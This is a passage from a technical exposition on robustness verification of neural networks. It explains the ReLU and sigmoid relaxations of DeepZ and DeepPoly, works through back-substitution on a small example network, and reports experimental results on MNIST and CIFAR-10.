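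DeepZ's formula also allows negative values for y, down to −1 here, although a ReLU never returns them. Leaving x out of the formula gives a tighter interval but loses the relation between y and the other neurons. With DeepZ's rule, y keeps half of every noise term in x, and these terms can cancel against those of other neurons in later layers.

### What the rule gains and loses

The AI2 example with four input points contains exactly this ReLU. Its first neuron has the value x = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which lies between −2 and 2, and the ReLU of its second neuron is stable. With ε4 as the new symbol, DeepZ's rule gives

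y1 = 0.5 + 0.25ε1 + 0.5ε2 − 0.25ε3 + 0.5ε4,
y2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3.

The property to prove is y2 ≥ y1. The difference y2 − y1 has centre 1.5 and coefficients 0.25, −0.5, 0.75 and −0.5. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2, so the lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. AI2's proof succeeds because its join happens to add no points here. DeepZ includes the false point (1.5, 1), which corresponds to x = 1, where the true value of y1 is also 1. DeepZ's rule is therefore not always better than AI2's, but it does better in larger networks, where AI2's hundreds of joins each add false points.

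The smallest area also does not guarantee the tightest bound on a particular property. In the example network from the 2025 monograph on abstract interpretation, whose second ReLU has inputs between −0.7 and 0.5, robustness requires 1.5 − r1 + 2r2 to be positive. Boxes give the exact minimum, 0.2. DeepZ's rule gives a lower bound of about 0.117, because its zonotope contains points where r2 is slightly negative. This still proves robustness, but with a smaller margin. The verifier can minimize area without knowing which property it will have to prove. Singh and colleagues considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but this would take too long and would no longer treat neurons separately.

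The rule is fast because it treats neurons separately. For each ReLU, DeepZ adds up the absolute values of x's coefficients to find l and u, multiplies the coefficients by λ, and appends one new term, which takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. The ReLUs in a layer don't affect each other's formulas, so DeepZ can process them in parallel. It also replaces each coefficient with a tiny interval to cover rounding errors.

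DeepZ's running time depends mostly on the number of noise symbols. An L∞ region around an MNIST image starts with 784 symbols, one for each pixel, and each unstable ReLU adds another. At an affine step, DeepZ multiplies the weight matrix by the matrix of noise coefficients, so every additional symbol makes all later layers slower. A larger ε widens the neurons' intervals and makes more ReLUs unstable, so DeepZ takes longer on larger regions even for the same network.

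### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises in the same way from −1 to 1. AI2 had no rule for either. Both functions have an S shape, with a slope that increases up to a midpoint and then decreases. On any interval [l, u], the slope is therefore smallest at one of the ends. DeepZ uses this smallest slope,

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

where f is the activation function and f′ its derivative.

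Since f rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ everywhere on the interval, the difference f(x) − λx never decreases. It is smallest at l and largest at u. The graph must therefore lie between two lines of slope λ, a lower one through (l, f(l)) and an upper one through (u, f(u)). The resulting formula is

y = λx + μ1 + μ2·ε_new,

with μ1 = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ2 = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)). For the sigmoid on the interval from −2 to 2, this gives approximately y = 0.105x + 0.5 + 0.171ε_new.

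This formula keeps the exact output interval, so y ranges from f(l) to f(u). Singh and colleagues made this a requirement and minimized the area only among the parallelograms that satisfy it. Their ReLU rule doesn't meet it, since it allows negative outputs. For tanh, dropping the requirement can make the parallelogram much smaller. *From Points to Sets* (2026), a paper on safety verification in the latent space, uses zonotopes with the slope of the chord, the line joining the two ends of the graph. For tanh between −2 and 2, the chord's slope of 0.48 gives an area of about 2.3, compared with about 6.6 for DeepZ's slope of 0.07. However, the chord formula allows outputs between −1.25 and 1.25, while the true range is −0.96 to 0.96.

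A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a noise symbol whenever its input can vary, because the function is curved everywhere. The number of symbols and the running time are therefore almost independent of ε.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with L∞ regions of various sizes and a limit of ten minutes per run. They trained networks in up to three ways: without any defence, with attacks similar to projected gradient descent (PGD), and with DiffAI. PGD takes many small steps towards a misclassification. Training on the images it finds makes a network harder to attack, but this training does not optimize a provable bound.

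The DeepZ paper compared DeepZ with AI2 and Fast-Lin on one fully connected MNIST network with 610 ReLUs, for ε between 0.005 and 0.03. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It encloses each ReLU between the same two lines as DeepZ. DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower than both and proved considerably fewer. Fast-Lin accepted only fully connected ReLU networks, whereas DeepZ also handled convolutional networks and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers and the separate paths later merge.

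DeepZ's ReLU rule was therefore a clear improvement over AI2's, but it was no more precise than what other researchers already had. The reviewer who asked about triangles also noted how close the method was to Fast-Lin and called the paper "an interesting albeit marginal addition to the state of the art". The reviewer also questioned the comparison with a duality-based verifier, which had timed out on every run. Singh and colleagues had implemented that verifier with slow, optimization-based bounds, although it also works with interval bounds.

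On larger networks, the results depended strongly on how Singh and colleagues had trained them. For the fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, PGD training with ε = 0.3 gave the best results, with DeepZ proving 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. On a small convolutional network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved 95% at ε = 0.1 and took no more than 2 seconds on average. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ did not prove much more about the fully connected network after PGD training than about the undefended one. It proved 75% at ε = 0.01 on a small convolutional network trained with DiffAI.

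DeepZ also worked on sigmoid and tanh networks. On the fully connected MNIST networks trained with PGD, it proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 for both functions. On a medium-sized convolutional network at ε = 0.1, it proved 82% with sigmoid but only 33% with tanh. The tanh network may be less robust, or its robustness may be harder to prove. Another reviewer had suggested attacking the networks, since the share of images that survive an attack is an upper limit on the share any verifier could prove robust. The published paper reports no such attacks.

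The sigmoid and tanh results on CIFAR-10 cover very small perturbations. At ε = 0.0012, DeepZ proved 82% of the properties on a sigmoid network and 46% on a tanh network. Ordinary image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a region of this size around an image contains no other image that such a file could store.

Singh and colleagues used only DiffAI training for the largest networks. The last row of the table comes from the SRI Lab's ERAN documentation.

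| Dataset | Network | Neurons | ε | Verified robustness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |
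| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 46 s |

ERAN calculates verified robustness as a share of the images that the network classifies correctly, so these percentages don't measure the network's accuracy on unchanged images. Each percentage is based on at most 100 images. If those images were a random sample, a result of 97% could mean a true rate of about 91% to 99%.

### How much the training helped

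The 97% on a network with 88,500 neurons was a large step up from AI2, whose biggest network had about 53,000. But AI2's networks had ordinary training and were tested only against brightening, while ConvSuper was trained to keep its bounds small. The reviewers knew from earlier work that networks trained to be verifiable are much easier to verify than others. The 97% shows that DeepZ can process a network of that size and that its bounds are tight enough for these particular weights. The table includes no undefended network of comparable size, so it doesn't show how DeepZ would do on one.

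DiffAI training probably also shortened the running time. Narrower intervals straddle zero less often, so DeepZ adds fewer noise symbols. The ConvBig results on MNIST fit this explanation, since the average time more than triples between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 even though the weights are the same. An undefended network with 88,500 neurons could have many more unstable ReLUs and take much longer than 133 seconds, or run out of memory.

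The fall from 97% to 37% on ConvBig has two possible causes. Some images probably have real adversarial examples at ε = 0.3, and for others the zonotope may have become too large to prove robustness. A reviewer asked for tests at ε = 0.3 because research on MNIST attacks commonly uses that size. DeepZ proves robustness for only a minority of images at that size, even after training designed to help.

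The experiment with 610 ReLUs gives better evidence about the verifier itself, since all three programs analyzed the same weights. It supports the claim that DeepZ is faster and more precise than AI2, but only for one small network and perturbations of up to 0.03. The experiments on large networks show what DeepZ and DiffAI can achieve together. Someone who needs a provable network and can choose how to train it may find this more relevant than the verifier's performance on networks not trained for verification.

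### The same rule in 2026

Researchers still use DeepZ's ReLU formula in new verifiers. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) use it to bound how much a network's outputs change when engineers store its numbers with fewer bits. They pass one zonotope through the original network, using DeepZ's λ and μ, and another through the reduced-precision version, which also rounds its values and clamps them to a fixed range. They derive a formula for rounding and clamping together that adds a single new noise symbol, and they choose its slope to make the enclosing strip as narrow as possible, the same criterion DeepZ applies to the ReLU.

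Debbas and colleagues also tested a more precise version that adds the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unstable ReLU. The inequalities cut DeepZ's parallelogram down to the triangle, but finding bounds then requires solving linear optimization problems. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the plain zonotopes were on average almost 300 times faster than an existing method based on polyhedra. The version with inequalities gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower than the polyhedra method's for the two smallest input regions, but the polyhedra method was more precise for larger ones.

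Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, apply the ReLU rule to a stronger property than local robustness. Global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs, not just the inputs near one chosen image. No useful classifier satisfies it literally, because some nearby pairs lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two labels. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the labels to agree only if the network is sufficiently confident about one of the two inputs or, in a weaker version, about both.

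The program TwoSafe follows both inputs through the network at once, using one zonotope for each run and a third that bounds the difference between the runs directly. Subtracting the first two zonotopes would be too imprecise, because each run adds its own noise symbol at an unstable ReLU and the two symbols don't cancel. The subtraction would allow for different outputs even if the inputs were identical. If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the zonotopes and tries again.

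TwoSafe proved global robustness for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs that recognizes human activities from sensor data. The proof took about 1.4 seconds for differences of up to 0.001 in each input and a confidence threshold of 0.6. The previous verifier for this property ran out of memory on that network, and its developers had tested it only on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. On a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, TwoSafe took almost two hours for a threshold of 0.7. These networks are far smaller than ConvSuper, but each proof covers a large region of inputs instead of a small area around one image.

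## DeepPoly: one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron

Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in January 2019, a month after DeepZ. DeepPoly replaces the zonotope with an abstract domain designed for neural networks. The domain consists of restricted polyhedra in which every neuron has exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

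### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly treats a network as a list of variables x1, x2, …, xn in the order in which the network computes them. The inputs come first. Each hidden neuron has two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for the output of its activation function. For every variable xi, DeepPoly stores two linear expressions and two numbers such that

Ai(x) ≤ xi ≤ Bi(x) and li ≤ xi ≤ ui.

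The linear bounds Ai and Bi are each a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that come before xi in the list. The numerical bounds are li and ui. The shape consists of all points (x1, …, xn) that satisfy the linear bounds, so it never needs more than 2n inequalities, whereas an unrestricted polyhedron can need any number of them.

DeepPoly stores the numerical bounds l and u because the rule for a ReLU depends on the interval of its input. With the bounds already available, applying the rule takes constant time. They don't make the shape smaller, because Singh and colleagues require that the box [l1, u1] × … × [ln, un] always contain the whole shape. They prove that each of their transformers preserves this invariant.

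Zonotopes relate neurons to each other through shared noise symbols, while DeepPoly relates each neuron to earlier neurons. Its lower and upper bounds can have different slopes, so the region between them doesn't have to be symmetric. DeepPoly can therefore enclose the ReLU in ways that a zonotope can't represent.

### The ReLU rule

Let x be the input of a ReLU, with values between l and u, and let y be its output. If the ReLU is stable, DeepPoly sets both linear bounds to x or both to 0, which is exact. If it is unstable, three inequalities describe the triangle around its graph:

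y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly keeps the upper line, which joins the two ends of the graph, and one of the two lower lines, y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. Any lower bound y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 would also be sound, because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive. Later verifiers optimize the slope λ, as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does for each property.

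DeepPoly chooses the lower line that gives the smaller area in the xy-plane. The area between the upper line and the line λx is

½(u − l)·(u − λ(u + l)).

This expression is linear in λ, so the area is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. The area is ½u(u − l) at λ = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) at λ = 1. DeepPoly therefore uses y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

The numerical bounds for y are λl and u. If DeepPoly has chosen the line y ≥ x, then λ = 1 and the lower bound is l, which is negative even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. Setting this bound to 0 would violate the invariant, because the linear bounds still allow negative values.

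### Why there is only one lower line

Keeping both lower lines would give the exact triangle, but the number of bounds would grow exponentially. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes y1 + y2, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of unstable ReLUs with inputs x1 and x2. To bound the sum from below in terms of x1 and x2, the verifier can use 0 or x1 for y1, and 0 or x2 for y2. This gives four lower bounds: 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2. Each is the tightest for some values of x1 and x2, so the verifier can't discard any.

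In general, a weighted sum with p positive and q negative coefficients has 2^p lower bounds and 2^q upper bounds if every term is the output of an unstable ReLU. The negative coefficients matter for the upper bounds because the largest value of −y depends on the smallest value of y. In a layer of 200 neurons with 100 positive weights, a single neuron would have 2^100 (about 10^30) lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply them again. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each neuron, so each bound is always a single expression.

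### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

DeepPoly also has rules for sigmoid and tanh. Let g be either function, c the slope of the chord that joins the two ends of its graph over [l, u], and m the smaller of the slopes g′(l) and g′(u). The lower line passes through the left end of the graph, and the upper line passes through the right end. Their slopes depend on the signs of l and u:

- The lower line has slope c if l > 0, and slope m otherwise.
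- The upper line has slope c if u ≤ 0, and slope m otherwise.

Both functions lie above their chord for positive inputs, where they curve downwards, and below it for negative inputs. The numerical bounds g(l) and g(u) give the exact range.

If the interval contains both negative and positive inputs, both lines have slope m, and the result is the same parallelogram that DeepZ uses. If all inputs have the same sign, one of the lines is the chord, which is a diagonal of DeepZ's parallelogram, so DeepPoly's region has half the area. For the sigmoid between 1 and 3, the area is about 0.13 with DeepPoly and 0.26 with DeepZ.

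A max-pooling neuron returns the largest of several inputs. If the numerical lower bound of one input is above the upper bounds of all the others, that input is always the largest, and DeepPoly copies it exactly. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest numerical lower bound as the linear lower bound, and the highest numerical upper bound of any input as a constant upper bound. For example, if one input is between 0 and 3 and another is between 1 and 2, the output is at least the second input and at most 3. The constant upper bound doesn't preserve how the output varies with the inputs, but the rule avoids the separate cases that AI2 needs for each input that could be the largest.

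### Back-substitution

An affine step is exact, because DeepPoly can use the weighted sum itself as both the lower and the upper linear bound. But it still has to find the numerical bounds. It could insert the numerical bounds of the previous layer, as interval arithmetic does, but this would lose the relations between neurons. DeepPoly instead rewrites the expression in terms of earlier and earlier layers. To find the lower bound of a neuron, it performs these steps:

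1. Start with the neuron's weighted sum of variables from the previous layer.
2. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient with its linear lower bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its linear upper bound.
3. Add up the coefficients of each variable in the new expression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Replace each input that has a positive coefficient with its smallest value, and each input that has a negative coefficient with its largest value.

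For the upper bound, DeepPoly exchanges "lower" with "upper" and "smallest" with "largest". If the current expression is v + Σ wj·xj, step 2 for a lower bound is

v + Σ (max(0, wj)·Aj(x) + min(0, wj)·Bj(x)).

The sign rule keeps the bound sound. A term such as −3y is smallest when y is largest, so a lower bound on −3y requires an upper bound on y. The procedure always ends because linear bounds refer only to earlier variables.

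Most of the precision comes from step 3. If a variable enters the expression through two neurons, with coefficients 1 and −0.5, its contributions partly cancel, leaving a total coefficient of 0.5. Interval arithmetic would count both contributions in full.

Step 5 has a closed formula. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which uses DeepPoly's procedure on networks that encode data for transmission, gives it for several kinds of region. For an L∞ region of size ε around an image x0, the lower bound of c·x + d is

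c·x0 + d − ε(|c1| + |c2| + …).

Back-substitution also gives the tightest bound possible from the lines the verifier has chosen. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Fastened CROWN* for CROWN, which substitutes bounds in the same way. If every neuron has one lower and one upper line, and the verifier uses the same lines throughout, a linear programming solver would return the same bound but take much longer. The remaining imprecision therefore comes from the lines.

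### A network worked by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, then applies ReLU to get x5 and x6. The second computes x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6, then applies ReLU to get x9 and x10. The outputs are x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10.

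The property to prove is that x11 is always greater than x12, so that the network gives every input the same label.

The sums x3 and x4 both lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLUs in the first hidden layer are unstable. The two possible lower lines have the same area here, and DeepPoly uses 0:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5x3 + 1,
0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5x4 + 1.

For x7 = x5 + x6, both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0. The upper bound takes two substitutions:

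x7 ≤ (0.5x3 + 1) + (0.5x4 + 1) = 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 2,
x7 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2.

The two x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 1, x7 is at most 3. Adding the numerical upper bounds of x5 and x6 would have given 4.

For x8 = x5 − x6, the negative coefficient requires the opposite bound on x6:

x8 ≥ 0 − (0.5x4 + 1) = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 1 ≥ −2,
x8 ≤ (0.5x3 + 1) − 0 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

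In the second hidden layer, x7 is never negative, so its ReLU is stable and x9 equals x7. The ReLU for x8 is unstable, and its two possible lower bounds again give relaxations of equal area, so DeepPoly uses 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5x8 + 1.

The lower bound of x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For the upper bound, DeepPoly goes back one layer at a time:

x11 ≤ x7 + (0.5x8 + 1) + 1 = x7 + 0.5x8 + 2,
x11 ≤ (x5 + x6) + 0.5(x5 − x6) + 2 = 1.5x5 + 0.5x6 + 2,
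x11 ≤ 1.5(0.5x3 + 1) + 0.5(0.5x4 + 1) + 2 = 0.75x3 + 0.25x4 + 4,
x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The numerical bounds of the outputs are not enough to prove the property. Since x11 lies between 1 and 5.5 and x12 lies between 0 and 2, subtracting the intervals only shows that the difference is between −1 and 5.5. DeepPoly therefore adds a new variable, x13 = x11 − x12, and applies back-substitution to it:

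x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1.

The two x10 terms cancel before DeepPoly has to bound either. The remaining expression, x5 + x6 + 1, is at least 1 and at most x1 + 3, which is at most 4. So x13 lies between 1 and 4, and the property holds.

| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | Numerical bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −2 to 2 |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | −2 to 2 |
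| x5 | 0 | 0.5x3 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5x4 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | 0 to 3 |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | −2 to 2 |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | 0 to 3 |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5x8 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 1 to 5.5 |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | 0 to 2 |
| x13 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | 1 to 4 |

The true range of x13 is 1 to 3. The error comes from the upper lines of the first two ReLUs. At the input (1, 0), x3, x4 and the true outputs x5 and x6 all equal 1. The upper lines allow 1.5 for each output, so the upper bound on x7 is 3 instead of 2.

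### The same network with zonotopes and boxes

DeepZ also proves the property, but with a smaller margin. It represents the inputs as x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. Its rule for a ReLU with inputs between −2 and 2, y = 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5ε_new, then gives

x5 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3,
x6 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4,
x7 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4.

The coefficients of x7 add up to 2, so the zonotope gives it a range of −1 to 3, even though x7 is the sum of two ReLU outputs and can't be negative. It equals −1 when ε1, ε3 and ε4 are all −1. If ε2 = 0, for instance, x5 and x6 are then both −0.5, although the true outputs for the input (−1, 0) are both 0.

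This error causes another one in the next layer. DeepZ has to treat the ReLU for x7 as unstable, with l = −1 and u = 3, although it is in fact stable. The rule then gives x9 = 0.75x7 + 0.375 + 0.375ε5. All terms from x10 cancel in the difference of the outputs, which leaves

x13 = 2.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5.

Its range is 0.25 to 4. DeepZ and DeepPoly get the same upper bound, but DeepPoly's lower bound is exact.

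With boxes, x5 and x6 lie between 0 and 2, so x7 and x9 lie between 0 and 4. The first output, x11, is then between 1 and 7, and the second, x12, is between 0 and 2. This bounds their difference between −1 and 7, so the proof fails. If the verifier first simplifies x11 − x12 to x9 + 1, boxes give a range of 1 to 5 and the proof succeeds.

| Domain | Range of x7 | Range of x13 | x13 > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
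| Box | 0 to 4 | −1 to 7 | not proved |
| Box, after simplifying to x9 + 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | proved |
| DeepZ | −1 to 3 | 0.25 to 4 | proved |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | proved |
| True range | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | true |

DeepPoly can also allow negative ReLU outputs, but only when it uses the lower bound y ≥ x. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 3, its bounds allow outputs down to −1, while DeepZ's parallelogram allows them only down to −0.75. DeepPoly does better on this network because it uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 for both ReLUs in the first hidden layer.

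### Comparing the areas

DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU. The lower line has slope u/(u − l) in DeepZ and slope 0 or 1 in DeepPoly. DeepPoly picks the slope that gives the smallest area, so its area is never larger than DeepZ's. The areas are as follows, with |l| written for −l.

| Input interval | Exact triangle | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| l to u | u·\|l\|/2 | u·\|l\| | min(u, \|l\|)·(u + \|l\|)/2 |
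| −2 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −3 to 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| −9 to 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 5 |

DeepPoly's relaxation has the same area as DeepZ's when the input interval is symmetric around 0. The further the interval lies to one side, the closer DeepPoly's area is to the triangle's. For inputs between −9 and 1, for example, the ReLU returns 0 over most of the interval, where DeepPoly's lower bound y ≥ 0 is exact. DeepZ's lower line has slope 0.1 and falls to −0.9 at the left end.

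But DeepPoly's shape doesn't always lie inside DeepZ's. For inputs between −3 and 1, DeepPoly's bounds allow an output of 0 at x = 1, where the true output is 1. The lowest output in DeepZ's parallelogram at x = 1 is 0.25.

### Why a smaller area can give looser bounds

The area measures how tightly a shape encloses one ReLU, but doesn't account for what later layers do with its output. Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, y = max(0, x), and a later neuron computes y, y − x/2 or y − x. A network can compute such a difference if a stable neuron in the same layer also depends on x. The true minimum is 0 in all three cases. The table below gives the lower bounds from three lower lines, each of which encloses an area of 4 with the upper line.

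| Lower line | Bound on y | Bound on y − x/2 | Bound on y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| y ≥ x/2 (DeepZ) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| y ≥ x | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each line is exact for one expression and loses precision on the other two. Lyu and colleagues point out that different neurons in the next layer may therefore need different lines for their best bounds, but DeepPoly chooses one line for each ReLU and uses it everywhere.

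A smaller area can even give a looser bound. For x between −3 and 1, DeepPoly's area is 2 and DeepZ's is 3. If a later neuron computes y − x/4, DeepZ's lower line gives the exact minimum of 0, while DeepPoly's gives −0.25.

The choice also matters in the two-input network, where the two possible lower lines give the same area for each of x5 and x6. If DeepPoly used x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4 instead, the lower bound of x7 would be 2x1, or −2. The ReLU for x7 would then appear unstable, with inputs between −2 and 3, and DeepPoly would use the lower line x9 ≥ x7. The lower bound of x13 would be 2x1 + 1, or −1, and the proof would fail.

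*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this network with a modified DeepPoly that does break ties this way. The analysis still finds that x7 is at least 0, because the modified DeepPoly always sets the numerical lower bound of an unstable ReLU to 0. It also computes a numerical bound at every layer during back-substitution and keeps the best one, which here comes from x5 + x6 ≥ 0 + 0. Dropping the original invariant is sound in this case because no ReLU output is negative.

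Similar problems occur with sigmoid networks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two sigmoid neurons whose inputs lie between −2 and 2. The network is robust if a certain difference of outputs is positive. With lines chosen to minimize the area between them, the computed bounds on the difference are −0.079 and 6.073, which don't prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues then use the tangents at the two ends of the graph, which are the lines DeepPoly's rule gives for this interval. These lines are about six times as far apart, but the bounds tighten to 0.177 and 5.817, which proves the network robust.

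The smaller-area lines stay close to the curve in the middle but overshoot it at the ends. They allow outputs between 0.064 and 0.935, while the sigmoid's true range here is 0.119 to 0.881. The tangents are exact at the ends, where the extreme outputs occur.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three verifiers that choose their sigmoid lines by different rules. Of the 20 networks tested, VeriNet proved robustness for the largest perturbations on 13 and DeepCert on the other seven. The two were within 3% of each other on every network, so the choice between their two rules had little effect on average perturbation size. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) credits DeepPoly with discovering that a smaller area can improve the result, though DeepZ had already chosen its slopes by area. It also notes that the smallest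 area doesn't always give the most precise result.

The alternative is to choose the lines of all neurons together so that the final bound is as tight as possible. *DualApp* (2022) calls this network-wise tightness, as opposed to the neuron-wise tightness that area measures. Finding the best combination is a non-convex optimization problem, so it is hard to solve for large networks. Zhang and colleagues found that the problem is easier for networks without negative weights. Every output of such a network rises or stays the same when an input increases, so the extreme values occur when all inputs are at their smallest or largest. Lines that are exact at both ends of each interval then give exact bounds for the whole network.

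### The cost of back-substitution

Back-substitution takes up most of DeepPoly's running time. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, the expression for one neuron has up to n terms at any layer. To go back through an affine layer, DeepPoly replaces each term with a weighted sum of up to n variables, which takes about n² multiplications. Going back through a ReLU layer takes only n, because each linear bound refers to a single variable. There are up to L layers to go through, so computing the bounds for one neuron takes O(n²L) operations.

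A layer has n neurons, so the bounds for the k-th layer take about k·n³ operations. DeepPoly repeats the procedure for every layer, because it needs numerical bounds before it can choose the lines for the next ReLUs. The total is

n³(1 + 2 + … + L), or O(n³L²).

Doubling a network's depth roughly quadruples the number of operations DeepPoly needs, and doubling its width multiplies that number by about eight. For a layer of 200 neurons, going back through one affine layer takes about 8 million multiplications for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds.

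*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) derives the same complexity by writing back-substitution as matrix multiplication. Each row of one matrix holds the current expression for one neuron in the layer. Multiplying this matrix by the matrix of the preceding affine layer gives the expressions in terms of the layer before that. The neurons' expressions don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them in parallel.

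DeepZ also needs O(n³L²) operations in the worst case, when every ReLU is unstable and adds a noise symbol. But the length of its formulas varies with the size of the perturbation, while DeepPoly's expressions have at most n terms.

### Stopping early

DeepPoly can save time by stopping back-substitution before it reaches the inputs and inserting the numerical bounds of the layer where it stopped. In the two-input network, stopping at x5 and x6 gives x7 a range of 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, because the substitution ends before the x2 terms cancel. Singh and colleagues also suggest back-substituting to the inputs for only some of the neurons. If DeepPoly limits the number of steps to a constant, the running time for the whole network falls to O(n³L), which is linear in the depth instead of quadratic.

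Zhong and colleagues developed this idea in a program called BBPoly, which divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers. For each block, it stores linear bounds on the block's last layer in terms of its first, so back-substitution can cross the whole block in one step. One version stores bounds that refer directly to the network's inputs.

The jumps can lose cancellations inside a block. In the two-input network, the upper bound of x11 depends on x7 + 0.5x8. DeepPoly rewrites this as 1.5x5 + 0.5x6, which cancels half of x6. BBPoly summarizes x7 and x8 separately, so it loses this cancellation and its upper bound for x11 is 6 instead of 5.5.

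The loss varied widely between networks. Zhong and colleagues tested BBPoly, with blocks of three affine layers, and the original DeepPoly on the first 100 images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations. The table gives the number of images verified and the average time per image.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | BBPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 9×200 | 0.01 | 67 images, 3.6 s | 18 images, 3.2 s |
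| MNIST, fully connected, 6×500 | 0.01 | 98 images, 7.4 s | 97 images, 5.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.006 | 31 images, 91 s | 31 images, 42 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.012 | 11 images, 93 s | 9 images, 42 s |

On the 9×200 network, BBPoly verified almost three quarters fewer images than DeepPoly and took only about a tenth less time. Larger blocks helped somewhat, and BBPoly verified 37 images with blocks of five layers. On ConvBig, it verified nearly as many images as DeepPoly in less than half the time. In a separate test on eight networks, Zhong and colleagues found that each additional step of back-substitution narrowed the output intervals less than the one before.

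The savings were much greater on an 18-layer residual network with 558,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI. DeepPoly needed about 41 hours for one image on an ordinary processor. BBPoly averaged 54 minutes when limited to four steps of back-substitution, and 16 minutes with summaries that referred directly to the inputs. Both versions of BBPoly verified 29 of the 46 images that the network classified correctly, at ε = 8/255. DeepPoly didn't finish any of them within the three-hour limit, so it is unclear how many images BBPoly failed to verify because of its shortcuts.

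## DeepPoly in experiments: what it proved and how long it took

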